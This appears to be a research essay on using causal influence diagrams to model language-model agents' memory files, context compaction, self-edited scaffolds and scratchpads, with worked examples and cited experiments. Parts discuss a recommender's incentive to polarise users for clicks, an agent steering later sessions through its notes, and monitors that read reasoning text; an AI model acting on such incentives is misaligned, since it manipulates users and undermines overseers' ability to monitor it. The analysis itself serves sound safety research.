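# Memory, scratchpads and editable scaffolds in causal models of AI agents' incentives

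## What agents can write, and how influence diagrams show incentives

A language-model agent is a large language model joined to ordinary software that feeds it text, carries out the commands it outputs and calls it again with the results. Many such agents now work on tasks that outlast a single run, and they leave notes, instructions, tools and sometimes parts of their own software for the next run to use. A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that shows what a decision-maker might gain by observing or influencing a variable. For a language-model agent, that variable can be something it will later read or execute. An agent that can write its own future input can influence its future decisions, and the diagrams can help us analyze whether it has any reason to.

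### What carries over between runs

A language model itself carries nothing over from one call to the next. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write a language model as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, from a prompt $p$ to an answer $a$. The parameters, or weights, stay the same between calls, and no hidden variable keeps a history. Software usually draws the answer at random from probabilities the model computes, so the same prompt can produce different answers, but the probabilities depend only on the weights and the prompt. A chatbot appears to remember the last message only because the software around the model sends that message again, out of the user's sight, along with the new one.

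The scaffold is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps its files and decides when to call it again. Much of the literature calls it the harness. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output, and a session is one run of the agent that starts from a fresh context. Unless someone retrains the model in between, information can pass from one session to the next only through a store outside the weights, which the earlier session can write and the later one reads. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold with its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. With the weights fixed, the agent after $t$ rounds of rewriting is $(\theta, \Sigma_t)$, and every difference between rounds is in $\Sigma$.

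The simplest thing an agent can write there is a memory file. Claude Code, a coding agent, begins every session with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's documentation, it keeps a directory of notes for later sessions on the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, deadlines, and places to look things up. The scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less, at the start of each conversation. Longer files stay on disk until the agent opens them. The user can edit or delete all of these notes. Developers who build their own agents can add similar memory with Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which includes a standing instruction for the model to assume that its context "might be reset at any moment". The model only requests a write, and the developer's software performs it and can check or strip the text first.

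GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keeps database entries instead. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains that when a session starts, the scaffold fetches the most recent memories for the code repository and puts them in the prompt. Each memory cites places in the code, which the prompt instructs the agent to check before relying on the memory. The agent is also told to store a corrected version if the code contradicts the memory, and to store the memory again if it holds up and proves useful. In the announcement of the public preview, GitHub (2026) added that entries expire after 28 days and that Copilot's features share them, so a note from the coding agent can reach the code reviewer. *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (GitHub, 2026) distinguishes a user's private preferences from facts about a repository,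 which all its contributors can see. An agent may therefore read notes written by a different agent or during work for a different person. *Agent Memory* (2026) points out that such a store also differs from the fixed document collections that language models have long searched, because its contents come from the agent's own interactions and can later be summarised, linked or rewritten through them.

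A scratchpad is shorter-lived text that the model writes into its own context while working towards an answer, as Claude Opus 5 does at length when a developer sets its reasoning effort high. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a puzzle that shows why this is useful, in which 4, 9, 10 and 13 must be combined by arithmetic to make 24. A model can write "10 − 4 = 6", then "13 − 9 = 4", then "6 × 4 = 24", and each line becomes part of the input for producing the next. The scratchpad is lost when the session ends, unless the agent or the scaffold copies it into the store.

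Letta, a platform for building agents, lets an agent edit its own prompt. Letta's *Memory Blocks* describes blocks as pieces of text, each with a size limit, that are stored in a database. The scaffold compiles the context from their current values every time it calls the model. According to Letta's *Agent memory & architecture*, the agent has tools to insert text into a block, replace a passage or rewrite the whole block. A developer can make a block read-only. Blocks differ from ordinary files in how they enter the context. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agent memory, distinguishes between files in the same way. The scaffold injects rule files in full before the agent does anything, whereas other workspace files enter the context only if the agent reads them.

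Agents can also leave tools for later sessions to run. In the experiments of *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), Claude Opus 5 works on one program over many sessions. Each session starts by resetting the workspace to the last commit, which is the last version the agent saved in the version-control system Git. The agent can write itself tools, but they carry over to the next session only if it commits them. The model, the task and the software that runs the sessions stay the same throughout.

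Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, removed most of that last restriction and let the agent edit the control loop. The starting scaffold was 49 lines of Python: a short system prompt, one tool for running shell commands, and a loop that calls the model, executes the commands in its reply, appends the results and stops when a reply contains no commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with frozen weights, first solved a batch of 60 tasks on this scaffold. A fresh session of the same model on the same scaffold then read the records of those attempts and rewrote the code. After five rounds the scaffold had 430 lines. The additions included rules for shortening long command outputs and compacting the history of a run, so the agent had written code that controls how much of a run the model can still see later on. On tasks the agent had not practised, the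 new scaffold scored about five points higher than the old one.

Such writes can change an agent's behaviour considerably without changing its weights. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) froze Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and compared three methods of rewriting the scaffold around it. One method, GEPA, rewrites a strategy section of the system prompt based on earlier attempts. On tool-use tasks where the agent should ask the user for missing details, GEPA raised the success rate by 15.5 percentage points from 53.8%. GEPA then continued rewriting the prompt on tasks that supplied every detail and penalised unnecessary questions. Afterwards, only 2.5 points of the gain on the original tasks remained.

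### Nodes, arrows and policies

Decision analysts used influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a system will tend to do if its training optimises it for some objective.

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes stand for the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximize. Chance nodes stand for all other facts about the world, which the agent may or may not be able to affect. Arrows represent causation, so changing a variable from outside can change the variables downstream of it but never those upstream. The arrows cannot form a cycle. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it marks something the agent can observe when it makes that choice.

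*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a fitness app as its running example. The decision is the daily calorie intake the app recommends, and the utility is the user's fitness. The user's activity and the step count from a tracker are chance nodes. Activity affects the step count, and activity and calorie intake both affect fitness. The app cannot measure activity directly, so the only information link runs from the step count to the recommendation.

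The graph gives the structure and no numbers. To get a model from it one adds, for every node except the decisions, the probability of each value given the values of its direct causes. The agent fills the remaining gap with a policy, which specifies for each decision $D$ the probability $\pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$ of each choice $d$, given the observations $\mathrm{pa}_D$. Model and policy together fix the probability of everything in the graph, and so the expected utility,

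$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{U} U \;\Big|\; \pi\Big].$$

An optimal policy is one that makes this as large as possible.

A language model has no identifiable component that corresponds to a utility node. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which the modeller treats the system as if it maximised some objective, provided that doing so predicts its behaviour well. The objective then needs no physical counterpart in the system. This seems reasonable to me as a modelling convention, but any incentive derived from the diagram is conditional on the objective being a good description of the agent. For a general-purpose language model, the objective is often the least certain part of the diagram.

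### When an observation is worth having

An observation helps an agent only if it carries information about utility beyond what the agent already sees. We can check this from the graph alone, using a rule called d-separation. The rule considers every path between two variables, including paths that run against the arrows. Along a chain, $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$, or a fork, $A \leftarrow B \rightarrow C$, information passes unless the middle variable is observed. Through a collider, $A \rightarrow B \leftarrow C$, information passes only if $B$ or something that $B$ causes is observed. The standard example is a burglar alarm that a small earthquake can also set off. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the security company has called to report the alarm, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely because it explains the call.

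Two variables are d-separated, given what has been observed, if every path between them is closed. They are then independent, given those observations, in every model that fits the graph. If some path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model.

The value of information of a variable $X$ is the gain in the best achievable expected utility from having an information link $X \rightarrow D$, compared with not having one. The definition applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, since otherwise the new arrow would close a loop. For a diagram with one decision, Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that the graph admits positive value of information for $X$ exactly when, with the link in place,

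$$X \not\perp U^{D} \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^{D} \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Here $U^D$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision, and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations. In words, a path from $X$ to some utility that the agent can affect must stay open after conditioning on the decision and everything else the agent observes.

Suppose the fitness app's user is active or inactive with equal probability, the right calorie advice scores 1 and the wrong advice 0, and the step count indicates the right advice 80% of the time. The app's best expected score is 0.5 without the step count and 0.8 with it, so the step count is worth 0.3. Observing activity directly would raise the score to 1, a further gain of 0.2. Suppose a program also estimates walking distance from the step count. The estimate is correlated with activity, but it is worth nothing to an app that already has the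 step count, because the only path from the estimate to fitness runs through the step count, and observing the step count blocks that path.

### When a variable is worth influencing

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a way for it to gain utility. The formal definition uses a counterfactual. Let the agent follow an optimal policy, but give $X$ the value it would have taken under some other decision $d$, and leave the decision's remaining effects as they were. If expected utility changes, for every optimal policy, the incentive is there:

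$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

The graphical test is much simpler than the definition. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through $X$ ($D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$). A variable that affects utility fails the test if the decision cannot affect it, however useful it would be to control. A side effect also fails if it has no directed path to a utility node, even if every optimal policy produces it.

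Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts. The system observes a model of the user's opinions and chooses which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. For instance, the system might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

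Suppose a calm feed leaves a moderate user moderate and an inflammatory feed polarises the user. The click rates below are again invented.

| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm feed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Inflammatory feed | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The calm feed has a click rate of 0.30. The inflammatory feed polarises the user and has a click rate of 0.60, so it is optimal. To apply the definition, we keep the inflammatory feed but give the user the opinions that the calm feed would have left. The click rate then drops to 0.20, so the inflammatory feed outperforms the calm one only because it changes the user's opinions.

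Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than actual clicks. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the incentive on opinions disappears. An incentive on predicted clicks remains, which the designers want because it keeps the recommendations relevant. In the example, the predictor scores the feeds for the original, moderate user, giving the calm feed 0.30 and the other 0.20, so the agent chooses the calm feed.

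If the predictor is trained on data from people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, it may score the inflammatory feed at 0.60, and the system will recommend what it recommended before. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw that post on its own.

If the path is missing, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, provided the graph has all the arrows it should. If the path is present, the theorem shows only that some choice of numbers produces the incentive. For example, if the 0.60 in the table is changed to 0.20, the graph stays the same but the calm feed becomes optimal. Its click rate is 0.30 whatever the user's opinions, so the incentive disappears. This is why the 2021 paper describes a graph as "admitting" an incentive and the 2019 paper describes it as being "compatible with" one.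 Showing that an incentive is present requires the numbers or an experiment. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or which of two would prevail.

A more basic difficulty for agents with memory is that the 2021 theorems cover only diagrams with a single decision. That is enough for a classifier or for a recommender that chooses once, but an agent that leaves itself a note makes at least two decisions, one when it writes the note and another when a later session reads it and acts. Everitt and colleagues mention a standard workaround, which is to assume a policy for the later decision in advance. The later decision then becomes a chance node, and the path test applies to the session that writes the note. This method cannot treat the later session as choosing well in its own right, given whatever note it finds. That requires a diagram with several decision nodes, where the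 results depend on how much the agent can recall, at each decision, of the earlier ones. If the agent can edit the rule by which it will later choose, the diagram also needs mechanism variables, which are nodes that represent such rules.

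## Drawing a memory store in an influence diagram

In the influence diagram of an agent that leaves itself notes, a node for the memory store sits between the decision to write to it and the later decision made after reading it. The modeller has to decide what feeds that node and who reads it. The smallest useful case is a coding agent with two sessions and a notes file. Suppose a project has two test servers, north and south, and only one works, with equal odds for each. Session 1 discovers which one works while fixing a bug. Session 2 must run a test on one of them, and its instructions don't indicate which one works.

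### Two sessions and a notes file

Let $S_t$ be the state of the world when session $t$ starts, including the code and the servers, and let $O_t$ be what that session observes of it. Session 1 finds the notes file in state $M_1$, and $O_1$ includes anything it reads there. It chooses an action $A_1$ on the outside world, such as the bug fix, and a write $W_1$ to the file. Users or the scaffold may make their own edits, $E$, before session 2 finds the file in state $M_2$. The scaffold retrieves text $R_2$ from the file and combines it with $O_2$ to build the context $C_2$. Session 2 chooses $A_2$ based on $C_2$.

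| Node | Type | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$, $M_1$ | chance | none |
| $O_1$ | chance | $S_1$, $M_1$ |
| $A_1$, $W_1$ | decision | $O_1$ |
| $S_2$ | chance | $S_1$, $A_1$ |
| $E$ | chance | $O_1$, $A_1$, $W_1$ |
| $M_2$ | chance | $M_1$, $W_1$, $E$ |
| $O_2$ | chance | $S_2$ |
| $R_2$ | chance | $M_2$, $O_2$ |
| $C_2$ | chance | $O_2$, $R_2$ |
| $A_2$ | decision | $C_2$ |
| $S_3$ | chance | $S_2$, $A_2$ |
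| $U_1$, $U_2$ | utility | $S_2$ for $U_1$, $S_3$ for $U_2$ |

Session 2 could write to the file too, but with no third session to read it, that write would have no effect in the diagram. Leaving out the utilities, which are functions of the states, the joint distribution is

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^{\pi} = {} & P(s_1)\,P(m_1)\,P(o_1 \mid s_1, m_1)\;\pi_1(a_1, w_1 \mid o_1) \\
& \times P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\,P(e \mid o_1, a_1, w_1)\,P(m_2 \mid m_1, w_1, e) \\
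& \times P(o_2 \mid s_2)\,P(r_2 \mid m_2, o_2)\,P(c_2 \mid o_2, r_2)\;\pi_2(a_2 \mid c_2)\,P(s_3 \mid s_2, a_2).
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent supplies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The environment, the users and the scaffold fix everything else.

Indexing memory by time keeps the diagram acyclic, even though the agent changes the notes and the notes change the agent. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls this a feedback loop, but in its equations the action at step $t$ depends on what the agent reads from $M_t$, and the update produces $M_{t+1}$. Similarly, $W_1$ affects $M_2$ but not $M_1$, and every node in the table has its causes in earlier rows, so no arrow can lead back. A third session adds another block of the same shape. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) unrolls the standard model of reinforcement learning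 in this way, showing only three time steps to keep the picture readable.

The idea of a memory store that the agent controls is older than language-model agents. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define an external memory by its possible states, the possible writes, a starting distribution and an update rule $\Gamma(m' \mid m, w, o, a, r, o')$, where $r$ is the reward and $o'$ the next observation. At each step, their agent observes $\langle o, m \rangle$, the current observation and memory state, and chooses $\langle a, w \rangle$, an action and a write. The two-session diagram differs in that session 2 reads only what reaches its context, which may be a small part of $M_2$, and parties other than the agent can edit the store.

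### Choices that change the diagram

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a modeller could draw a decision node for every token. A larger unit is the call, which is one pass through the scaffold's loop. One user message can trigger dozens of calls (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Context Compaction Theory*). A single node per session combines all the session's calls into one decision.

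The diagram does not show anything the agent writes and reads back within a single node. One node per session therefore works for an index file that the scaffold loads once at the start, but not for the design in *Memory in the Loop* (2026), where the agent can read and write the store at every reasoning step. Reasoning text is a harder case, because the model rereads each line while producing the next.

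The natural boundary also varies between systems. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for robots in which each task is one user instruction and the message history can carry over from one task to the next. The scaffold also writes lasting notes to a file at the end of each task and loads them at the start of the next. If the diagram has one node per task, both the file and the history connect consecutive tasks. Whatever unit the modeller picks, each channel that crosses the boundary needs its own node or arrow.

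The agent's outside action and its write to memory can share a decision node or have one each. Toro Icarte and colleagues combine the two. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, compare this with making each write a separate action, which uses a time step but keeps the number of options small. By their count, an agent with four outside actions and three bits of memory has 7 options at each step if writes are separate, and 32 if every action is paired with a full setting of the memory.

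In an influence diagram, splitting the node lets the modeller remove the write and leave the action in place. The split raises the question of whether $W_1$ can depend on $A_1$. A language model's choices are partly random, so if the diagram has no arrow $A_1 \rightarrow W_1$, the note cannot report which of two fixes the agent happened to pick. With the arrow, nothing is lost, because any joint policy factorises as

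$$\pi_1(a_1, w_1 \mid o_1) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)\,\pi_1(w_1 \mid o_1, a_1).$$

Agents often write their notes after seeing the result of an action. In that case, the result also needs an information link to $W_1$.

Retrieval gets a separate node because a note that sits in the store unread has no effect on the session. *MemRL* (2026) writes the probability of an action as a sum over the items that retrieval might return,

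$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{m \in M} \mu(m \mid s, M)\; p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid s, m),$$

where $\mu$ is the retrieval rule and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ the response of a frozen language model. Suppose session 1 has noted the working server and retrieval returns that note 80% of the time. Session 2 picks the right server whenever it has the note, and guesses otherwise. Its success rate is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. An arrow straight from $M_2$ to $A_2$ would allow a success rate of 1, as if the session always read the whole file.

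Sometimes the agent chooses what to retrieve. In the system tested in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), the model lists the files in its memory directory and opens those whose names look relevant. $R_2$ then depends on a decision in session 2, which has an information link from the list of names. The writing session chose those names, so it influences both whether a later session opens the note and what that session finds there. This step can also fail. In one condition of a test with five facts, *Memory in the Loop* traced every miss to the agent's choices about reading rather than to the store.

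The last choice is how to represent readers other than the acting agent. If a grader reads the notes when scoring the work, the diagram needs a path from $M_2$ to utility that bypasses $A_2$. A user or second agent who reads the notes and then changes the code adds a path through $S_3$. Such readers are common. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of 13 open coding agents, found that Cline reads instruction files meant for other companies' tools alongside its own. Different parts of a store can also have different readers. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a separate memory agent write the store, which includes a status field that the acting agent never sees. A single node $M_2$ would hide that restriction, so each part with its own readers should have its own node.

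### Writes by the agent and writes by the scaffold

$W_1$ covers only the writes that the agent chooses. When *Inside the Scaffold* examined them, Cline and Gemini CLI both gave the model a tool for saving lasting instructions, which the scaffold loaded into later prompts. Codex CLI instead used a background process in which one model extracted memories from recent runs and another merged them, so the agent doing the work did not decide what to keep.

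Writes of the second kind belong to $E$. The process that makes them reads a record of the session, so the path $A_1 \rightarrow E \rightarrow M_2$ remains even if the agent has no write tool. Removing the tool removes $W_1$, but the agent still affects its store because what it does and says during the task shapes what the scaffold saves.

Some designs give the agent only part of the choice about what to store. One memory that Toro Icarte and colleagues tested lets the agent decide whether to save its current observation, but not what the saved entry contains. In Wang and colleagues' scaffold, a model proposes notes and scores them at the end of a task, and the scaffold keeps only those above a confidence threshold.

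Context compaction is probably the most common write that a scaffold makes. A language model accepts only a limited amount of text at once. When the history of a run approaches that limit, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, and the run continues from there. The full record may stay on disk, but the model no longer receives it. The alternative is to summarise the full record afresh for each query. Tirmazi and colleagues report that, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost \$13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Scaffolds therefore carry the compacted version forward, and the next compaction works on the output of the last.

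Compaction happens within a run, so the modeller has to split the run at that point into two decision nodes, with the summary as a chance node between them. The summary then takes the role of $M_2$, but with one arrow fewer than retrieval. $R_2$ depends on $O_2$ because the scaffold or the agent searches the store after seeing the current task. In Tirmazi and colleagues' model, the scaffold fixes the summary before the next query arrives, so the summary cannot depend on that query.

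The agent may not know that its context has been summarised. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, built a supervising process that pauses an agent, replaces its context with a summary written by another model, and then lets the agent resume. After one such compaction, Waites asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, and it said no. It described the summary accurately but explained it as a briefing supplied at the start of the conversation. When the scaffold added a count of compactions to the context, the same model answered correctly. In the diagram, the counter is a new information link. Without it, the agent observes the summary but not the process that produced it. Commercial scaffolds differ in how much they disclose. Claude Code tells the model that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript.

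Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, measured how much the summary can change later decisions. They froze a coding session just before its first compaction. The agent, which ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, had settled on a way to make text copy cleanly out of a terminal. It had stated the decision only in its reasoning and had not yet written the code. They then continued the session many times under different compaction methods:

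| What happened to the history | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Default summary, written by the same model | 13 of 35 |
| Woolford and Suzuki's rule-based method | 24 of 35 |

The default summariser does not receive the earlier reasoning. The rule-based method keeps every user message and all the text the agent had addressed to the user. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra continued the same session, the plan survived in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a variant of the rule-based method. The runs shared the same history up to the compaction, so this is good evidence for an arrow from the summary to the later decision. The runs can't be used to estimate how often compaction derails an agent, because Woolford and Suzuki picked a session in which it already had. The uncompacted runs also needed a slightly different configuration of the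 model.

Summaries lose some kinds of content more than others. In real sessions between users and coding agents, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can reread its files, but a rule that exists only in the context is lost once the summary omits it. *Governance Decay* (2026) likewise treats compaction's deletion of safety constraints as separate from the model's tendency to neglect text in a long context.

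Compaction belongs in a chance node when the scaffold triggers it and nothing has optimised the summary for the agent's objective. A chance node is no longer right once the agent controls compaction. Cline gives the model a tool for requesting it. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the agent has a compaction action, and reinforcement learning trains that action together with the coding, with success on the final task as the reward. A policy trained for utility then chooses the timing and content of the summary, so both belong in a decision node, as $W_1$ does.

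### Three ways to draw the later session

The table above makes $A_2$ a decision of the same agent, with both sessions serving the sum of the same utilities. The modeller looks for the pair of decision rules that solves

$$\max_{\pi_1,\, \pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U_1 + U_2 \mid \pi_1, \pi_2\,].$$

Toro Icarte and colleagues set up their learning problem this way, with a single policy that chooses both actions and writes to maximise total reward. The drawing fits an agent whose training rewarded results across sessions, but the formula idealises by letting the rules for writing and reading notes vary independently. Both sessions usually run on the same weights, so training that changes how the agent writes notes may also change how it reads them.

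The second drawing is the workaround already mentioned, with $A_2$ as a chance node that follows an assumed policy $\hat{\pi}_2(a_2 \mid c_2)$:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U_1 + U_2 \mid \pi_1, \hat{\pi}_2\,].$$

The single-decision tests then apply, provided that session 1 chooses its action and what it writes as one decision. This drawing is unusually practical for frozen language models, because a modeller can sample $\hat{\pi}_2$ by running the model on any context, including one that no session has yet produced. Woolford and Suzuki's counts estimate $\hat{\pi}_2$ in this way for one later choice under different summaries. Wu and colleagues used the same structure when they trained the memory agent by reinforcement learning while holding the acting agent fixed, so the acting agent, which reads the notes, was part of the memory agent's environment. Before any training, reminders from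 a prompted memory agent had raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on command-line tasks from 37.6% to 45.9%.

The third drawing treats session 2 as a separate agent with its own utility. The diagram becomes a game, with each decision and utility node labelled by its owner. A natural solution is an equilibrium, in which each rule is the best response to the other:

$$\pi_1 \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,U^{(1)} \mid \pi, \pi_2\,], \qquad \pi_2 \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,U^{(2)} \mid \pi_1, \pi\,].$$

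This drawing is needed when the objectives differ, for example when a coding agent's notes reach a reviewer whose job is to find faults in the code, or when session 2 works for another user. A change of model alone does not require it. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) concerns memory that agents built on different language models can share, and those agents may all pursue the same task.

The same software, two runs of one model with one notes file, can fit any of the three drawings, depending on what training rewarded and whose instructions each run follows. The choice matters because the drawings can differ on whether session 1 has a reason to steer session 2 or only to inform it.

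### Leaving the store out

If the modeller omits the store, session 2's rule becomes $\pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2)$, and the path

$$W_1 \rightarrow M_2 \rightarrow R_2 \rightarrow C_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow U_2$$

disappears. $W_1$ no longer leads to any utility node, so the path test finds no incentive to write anything, and the agent looks memoryless. In the server example, the best success rate the reduced diagram allows for session 2 is 0.5, when the real agent achieves 0.9.

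We can detect this error from logs. In the reduced diagram, $O_2$ blocks every path between $O_1$ and $A_2$, so once we know what session 2 observed at its start, knowing what session 1 observed should not help us predict session 2's choice. With the notes file in use, session 2 picks the north server 90% of the time when session 1 found north working and 10% when session 1 found south working. If choices differ like this between sessions with the same $O_2$, the graph is missing some channel.

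An experiment can also intervene on the store directly. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Every hour the scaffold started a fresh session and reset the island, so earlier sessions could affect later ones only through the agent's own files. Afterwards the agents attempted set tasks, such as building the tallest tower they could. Deleting the entries about a technique impaired the task that depended on it, and deleting a false belief improved performance.

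Sometimes a modeller leaves out $M$ but counts the notes file as part of the world, which is reasonable if it sits in the code repository. The diagram then still has a path from the first action to the second, $A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow A_2$. Peshkin and colleagues similarly think of external memory as a change an agent makes to its own later perceptions, like putting a book by the door to remember to take it to work. This version is correct, but it mixes the notes with every other effect of the first session's work, so the modeller can't ask what would happen if the agent could still edit code but could no longer write notes.

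A diagram of a single decision needs no memory store. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a coding agent receives a script and decides whether to run or reject it, with helpfulness and safety as the utilities. In the paper's method, however, the agent draws such a diagram itself. The scaffold puts a text version into the prompt, and the agent can revise it after each step. The agent then reads the revised diagram when making later decisions, but the example has no node for it.

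## Scratchpads: part of one decision, or decisions of their own

An influence diagram can put a model's whole scratchpad inside one decision node or give each line its own node. Both diagrams give the same probability for every answer, but only the second can show an incentive to shape the scratchpad's text, because it has nodes for that text.

### Two diagrams, one set of answers

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Let $C$ be the context at the start of a turn, $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ the steps of the scratchpad, $A$ the answer, and $U$ a utility that depends only on the answer. The first diagram, $C \rightarrow A \rightarrow U$, treats the scratchpad as part of how the model computes $A$, like the arithmetic inside the network. In the second diagram, each $Z_i$ is a decision with information links from $C$ and all earlier steps, and $A$ is the final decision, with information links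 from $C$ and every $Z_i$.

To get from the second diagram to the first, we sum over every scratchpad the model might have written:

$$\pi(a \mid c) = \sum_{z_1, \dots, z_n} \Big[ \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(z_i \mid c, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}) \Big]\, \pi_A(a \mid c, z_1, \dots, z_n).$$

Suppose a model can start an arithmetic problem with a line of careful working or a line of filler. It writes the working 80% of the time, and it answers correctly 90% of the time after the working and 60% after the filler. Its overall success rate is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$. This rate appears in the only decision node of the first diagram and is the combined result of two decision nodes in the second.

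In the first diagram, nothing lies between the decision and the answer, so there is no text to which we can apply the path test. In the second, we can treat the answering step as a chance node that follows the model's own rule, and add a chance node $T_1$ for the first line as it appears in the context. The path $Z_1 \rightarrow T_1 \rightarrow A \rightarrow U$ then admits an instrumental control incentive on $T_1$. The best first line is the working, which gives a success rate of 0.9. If we keep that choice but replace the text in the context with filler, the rate drops to 0.6, which confirms that the incentive is present.

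Usually this is harmless, since the model gains by leaving itself correct working. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes training in much the same terms, as a search for the reasoning that is most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for a scratchpad of this kind.)

People who train language models also have to choose what counts as one decision. *From r to Q* (2024) defines a decision for every token, with all the text so far as the state. *Back to Basics* (2024) treats the whole output as one action, because the reward comes only at the end and each new context is just the old one plus the latest token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that under these assumptions the token-by-token problem reduces to a single decision. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists a middle option, with one action per reasoning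 step.

That argument fails if the model calls a tool partway through. The tool's result comes from outside the model, and the later text depends on it. A single node would both cause the result and depend on it, which would create a cycle, so the modeller has to split the node at least at the tool call.

### When the text needs its own node

A modeller should first find out whether the scaffold keeps the scratchpad text after the turn ends. If the scaffold deletes the text, it can affect later turns only through what the model said or did. If the scaffold keeps it, the model reads it in later turns, and it needs a node for the same reason a memory store does.

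How to model the scratchpad also depends on who else reads it. As with a memory store, a grader that reads the text adds a path from the text to utility that bypasses the answer, and so does a monitoring system that can stop the agent. If the scaffold deletes the text and nobody else sees it, a single decision node covering both the scratchpad and the answer is enough to predict what the agent does to the outside world.

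The second diagram also assumes that the text affects the answer, which has to be tested by experiment. If a model would give the same answer whatever its scratchpad contained, the diagram should have no arrow from text to answer, and therefore no incentive on that path.

### Experiments that change the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early experiments of this type on a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit came from the text's content and not just from the extra computation.

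The reasoning in that study averaged four sentences. Current models write far more, and the effect of the text varies within a single scratchpad. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three open-weight models at every sentence, using only problems where the reasoning had helped. A model's confidence in its final answer typically jumped at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics and measured how often the answer stayed the same:

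| Share of numbers changed | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. That looks too strong, since heavy changes to the later text altered more than a quarter of the answers (bottom row). The two columns also differ because, for changes up to the boundary, the researchers removed all the later text, so the model answered from a damaged beginning alone.

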